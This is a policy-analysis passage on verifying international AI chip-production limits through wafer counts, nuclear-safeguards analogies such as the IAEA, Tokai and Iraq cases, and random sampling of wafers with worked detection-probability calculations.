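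*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, two of which include caps on chip production. One of the two, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap only AI chips. A wafer count alone is a poor check on this kind of cap. If the cap had been ten million Rubin-like accelerators in 2026, the 3-nanometre wafers would have been enough for 59 million. Counting TSMC's packaging as well would have lowered that maximum to 14 million, but inspectors would still have had to rule out four million illegal accelerators, plus any packaged elsewhere.

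Even a tight limit on the total number of chips is of little use for verifying a rule that permits only approved designs, because a fab could stay far below its maximum and still print a forbidden design on every wafer. Inspectors would need evidence about the designs, such as the scanner records that show how often the fab used each mask.

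## Combining the wafer count with sampling and other inspections

Scanner records are one of several kinds of evidence that could fill the gaps in a wafer count. Comparing a wafer count alone with the whole nuclear inspection system is a little unfair, because nuclear inspectors supplement the material balance with seals, cameras, building plans and random samples, and they also look for undeclared plants.

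### What nuclear inspectors use besides the balance

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring the same material twice. After measuring a container, inspectors can close it with a numbered seal that shows damage if opened. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras cover places that inspectors can't seal, such as a pool where cranes move spent fuel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors.

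In a fab, seals would work well on idle scanners, stored masks and wafers the operator has put on hold. Machines open the boxes on the production line hundreds of times before the wafers are finished, so inspectors would need cameras or automatic code readers there instead of seals.

Inspectors also check that a plant matches its plans, which the IAEA calls design information verification. An undeclared pipe could carry material around the operator's measurement point, and even an accurate balance would then miss the loss. The IAEA examines new plants, returns periodically, and keeps the right to do so until it has confirmed that a plant is decommissioned. In 1992 its board moved the deadline for describing a new plant from 180 days before nuclear material arrives to the moment a state decides to build. In a fab, inspectors would look for a second exit from the clean room or space for a hidden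 production line.

Inspectors need their own measurements, as one of the largest discrepancies at a declared plant shows. In January 2003, the Japanese government announced that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was nearly 26 significant quantities, or about 3% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted.

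The 206 kg was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. The power companies had used a computer model to estimate how much plutonium their reactors had made, and Tokai had measured how much was in the dissolved fuel. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), lists several causes. The reactor model had errors, the plant had underestimated how much plutonium stuck to discarded fuel tubes, and some plutonium had decayed while the fuel was in storage.

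The IAEA had also found problems with the plant's liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste tanks at random. The Japanese authorities received the results in 1998. They differed from the operator's declarations, and the operator then improved its measurements. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that in April 2003 the ministry revised the overall discrepancy down to 59 kg and ruled out theft or loss. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. The accounts alone could not have justified that confidence, because 59 kg is still about seven significant quantities.

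An earlier discrepancy at Tokai turned out to be plutonium dust. Officials confirmed in 1994 that 154 pounds (70 kg) of it had built up inside 17 glove boxes on a fuel production line, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

The number of working dies an operator reports could differ from the number a yield model predicts, leaving a gap like the 206 kg, although a fab would not lose wafers as dust. If the example fab made only H100 dies and 80% were usable, it would make about 30 million usable dies a year, and a 3% error in the prediction would be 900,000 dies. Inspectors would have to examine the rejected dies to find out whether the model or the operator was wrong, much as the IAEA had to sample the waste.

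### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's worst failure was missing Iraq's undeclared weapons programme. This happened because its system concentrated on plants that states had declared, and Iraq built much of the programme elsewhere, not because of an accounting error. Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers there. Luck also helped keep the record clean at declared plants. According to Baker, Iraq had planned to divert uranium from an inspected reactor too, and dropped the plan only because bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

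Under a standard safeguards agreement, inspectors on routine inspections may visit only agreed "strategic points". The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it rarely does, and in practice it needs credible evidence of a violation first. The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. According to Baker, the protocol opens uranium mines and mills to visits and cuts the notice for some inspections from 24 hours to two hours or less.

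Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, but inspectors still depend on outside help. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries. In all of them except Iraq, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

States that accept the protocol can also earn lighter inspections at their declared plants, once the IAEA concludes that they have no secret ones. The reasoning is that stolen material is less dangerous if there is nowhere to process it. This would be a weaker reason to relax inspections at a fab, because someone who stole finished wafers would need only a packaging plant and a data centre to use them.

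The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and Baker recommends that an AI agreement start with a limited system whose gaps the parties can close quickly. It could start with wafer counts at declared fabs. Iraq hid nuclear work at undeclared sites, which is a good reason to include the right to visit such sites in the agreement from the beginning, even if inspectors seldom use it.

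### Baker's layers of inspection

Baker's scheme for verifying accounts of AI chips is an illustration, not a policy recommendation. It doesn't include a wafer count, which the last column below adds.

| How a state might cheat | Baker's checks | What a wafer count would add |
|---|---|---|
| Under-report what declared machines make | Instruments on machines or power systems, monitoring of the fab's purchases, checks on everything that leaves | A figure to compare with the instruments, purchases and shipments |
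| Hide extra machines in a declared fab | Searches for machines, checks of the building against its plans, monitoring of purchases and deliveries | A warning if the fab buys more blank wafers than it reports starting |
| Build a secret fab | Satellites and other intelligence, monitoring of suppliers' sales, short-notice inspections of suspected sites | A warning if suppliers sell wafers that no declared fab reports receiving |
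| Remove finished chips from declared sites | Random checks of chip identifiers, video surveillance | A list of the wafers the chips came from |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests a simpler check on output: inspectors could estimate the most chips a fab could make from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This requires little access, but the estimate leaves out any hidden capacity, and the paper identifies hiding capacity as the way to evade fab inspections. A wafer count has the same weakness if a hidden production line buys its wafers secretly.

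The checks at the exits have a precedent in a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and x-ray some of them.

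Wafers are much easier to carry out of a factory than missiles. The silicon in a box of 25 wafers weighs about 3 kg and, if 80% of the dies are usable, is enough for 1,250 H100s. Inspectors would have to search bags, toolboxes and machine parts leaving for repair, which is far more intrusive than weighing trucks. Exit checks would still make a large theft harder, since 2,000 wafers fill 80 boxes.

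Baker counts at least five layers of defence against chips at undeclared locations and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. If five independent checks each had an even chance of catching a violation, a violation would escape all five about 3% of the time. But checks at a fab may not be independent, because a government that controls the fab, its suppliers and its customers could falsify all their records consistently. If four of the five checks relied on those records, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of escaping all five would rise to 25%. A wafer count is therefore most useful when some of the numbers come from sources outside the government's control, such as a foreign wafer supplier or the inspectors' own code readers.

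### How feasible fab inspections are

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart put more emphasis on people in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Besides cameras and inventory audits, they suggest interviewing fab employees, protecting whistleblowers, and tracking the hundreds or thousands of experts who could help build a secret chip industry. An employee may know that a record is false even when it agrees with every other record.

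They rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year, but this means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. The rating assumes political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

Scher and Thiergart give a medium rating to tracking raw materials and components, and expect it to take one to three years. They are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Blank wafers clearly have this problem, so counting wafer purchases makes more sense as a check on particular fabs than as a worldwide system.

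An AI inspectorate could keep staff at every relevant fab all year, because so few fabs make cutting-edge AI chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, there are fewer than 20. The IAEA, by comparison, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They found that permanent inspection bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. For an AI treaty, they recommend continuous monitoring backed by on-site inspections, some of which would start automatically when the monitoring detects an anomaly. They argue that states rarely demand an inspection of a country with a powerful ally. A wafer account suits automatic triggers because a missing wafer code could start an inspection without any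 government making an accusation.

### Choosing wafers to check at random

Inspectors could pick wafers at random and compare their circuits with the designs the operator declared, rather than examine every wafer. The number of checks depends on how large a violation they want to detect. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* explains that sampling plans in nuclear safeguards aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity. For wafers, the corresponding amount is the threshold the parties have chosen.

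Suppose N wafers go through a fab in a year and M of them carry an undeclared design. A wafer picked at random is one of the M with probability M/N, so a single check misses with probability 1 − M/N. All of n checks miss with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. If inspectors want a probability p of finding at least one undeclared wafer, they need

1 − (1 − M/N)ⁿ = p

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

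The example fab processes 600,000 wafers a year. If 3,600 of them secretly carry H100s, enough for 100,000 accelerators counting only flawless dies, their share of the total, M/N, is 0.6%. A 95% chance of detection then requires n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.994), or about 500 checks, which is fewer than one wafer in a thousand. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which would take about 40, 120 and 380 checks at this fab.

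Sampling greatly lowers the upper bound on undeclared production. The count alone limits it only to the roughly 38 million H100 dies that fit on 600,000 wafers. If inspectors check 500 wafers at random and find only declared designs, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3,600 wafers carry undeclared ones. Even if every die works, 3,600 wafers make about 227,000 H100s, so the bound falls by a factor of more than 160.

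Smaller violations require more checks. The last column of this table assumes that each check has only a 50% chance of recognising an undeclared design.

| Undeclared wafers among 600,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Checks if each misses half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 200 | 9,000 | 18,000 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 undeclared wafers, inspectors would need to check about one wafer in seven, even with a perfect method. Sampling therefore works well for a limit of 100,000 H100s but poorly for a limit of 1,000.

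The checks don't have to ruin good products. A fab normally prints the same design all over a wafer, so inspectors could examine a die that failed its electrical test. Wasil and colleagues also suggest sampling chips midway through production. This would help inspectors look for matrix units, because they could examine the circuits before the fab covers them with wiring.

### Why the sample needs a complete count

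The formula works only if every wafer has a chance of being picked. If the operator leaves the 3,600 H100 wafers off the list, inspectors could check every wafer on it and find nothing. The wafer account makes the list trustworthy because inspectors can compare the codes of wafers started with those finished, scrapped and still in the line, and compare the total with purchases of blank wafers.

Inspectors need to check a larger sample when some wafers are unaccounted for. Suppose they want to rule out 2,000 undeclared wafers a year, but 50 scrapped wafers a month remain in doubt. Those 600 wafers might all carry accelerators, so inspectors have to use the sample to rule out another 1,400 on the list. That takes about 1,300 checks instead of 900.

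The draft treaty on superintelligence counts broken or defective AI chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. If the same rule applied to wafers, the operator couldn't remove a wafer from the account by calling it scrap, and inspectors would have fewer unexplained wafers to allow for.

Inspectors also need to prevent the operator from changing the records after learning which wafers they have picked. At nuclear fuel plants, the IAEA has operators submit "mailbox declarations" of their operating data in near real time, and inspectors then arrive on random dates at short notice. A fab could similarly declare each wafer's design and customer when it starts the wafer. Baker suggests making data centres keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator can't claim to have just shipped the ones inspectors ask to see. Holding finished wafers at the fab for a day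 or two would serve the same purpose.

Inspectors should spread their checks over the year. At 42 checks a month, they would have about a 96% chance of catching an operator who made all 3,600 H100 wafers in a single month, because those wafers would make up 7.2% of that month's wafers. If inspectors made all 500 checks during one announced visit, the operator could make the H100 wafers at another time.

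### When a check fails to recognise a design

The IAEA's definition of detection probability combines the chance of selecting a suspicious item with the chance of identifying it. If a check recognises an undeclared design with probability d, the formula becomes

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − d × M/N)

If d is 50%, inspectors who make 500 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 3,600 wafers. They need about 1,000 checks to get back to 95%.

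This calculation assumes that the misses are random, for instance because dust spoils some images. Extra checks don't help if the same disguise works every time. An inspector who looks only at die size could check every wafer of AMD's small computing dies and mistake them all for phone processors. A violator who knows the method will choose a disguise that defeats it, so inspectors should use several methods and not reveal in advance which method they will use on which wafers.

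Reading codes is a particularly weak check because codes can be copied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that inspectors confirm the serial numbers of a random sample of chips in data centres. It also warns that inspections can be forged, citing the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. A copied wafer code would mislead inspectors in the same way, so they have to look at the circuits as well.

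Checks can also raise false alarms. If the method wrongly flags 1% of compliant wafers, 500 checks a year will produce about five false alarms. With 3,600 undeclared wafers in the fab, those checks would include only about three of them, so most alarms would be false even during a serious violation. The IAEA handles such cases by using quick methods on many items and its most precise ones on a few, and by taking further samples when something looks wrong. In a fab, inspectors could photograph every wafer, examine a random sample more closely, and take dies apart under an electron microscope only when they can't otherwise explain a result.

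### What each finding costs the fab

The evidence inspectors need depends on what they must establish under an agreement. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab has shut down, neither of which exposes designs. Inspectors would also have to count and seal part-finished wafers, since another fab might complete them. The draft treaty would end monitoring once inspectors had overseen the closure.

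Inspectors have to see some of the circuits to confirm that a working fab makes only declared designs. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar secrecy at uranium enrichment plants. If a plant declares enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA can enter its centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation and take samples, under rules that protect the technology. A fab could agree to comparable visits, with fixed routes and instruments that stay on site.

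To reach a finding about customers, inspectors need business records more than designs. But if the agreement treats AI chips differently from other chips, they also need the design evidence to know which orders the rule covers.

The table below draws on the methods already described. No published proposal sets out the requirements in this form.

| Finding | Least evidence needed | What the fab discloses |
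|---|---|---|
| Total output is below a limit | A complete wafer account with verified scrap, and a safe assumption about dies per wafer | Production volumes and scrap rates |
| The fab has made nothing | Satellite images, electricity data, and sealed stocks of part-finished wafers | The number of unfinished wafers |
| All wafers carry declared designs | A complete wafer account, a register of designs, and random checks that can recognise them | Images of circuits and some details of customers' layouts |
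| All chips went to declared customers | Wafers and dies linked to orders, matching receipts from packaging companies and buyers, and checks on who owns the buyers | Customers' names, order sizes and delivery addresses |
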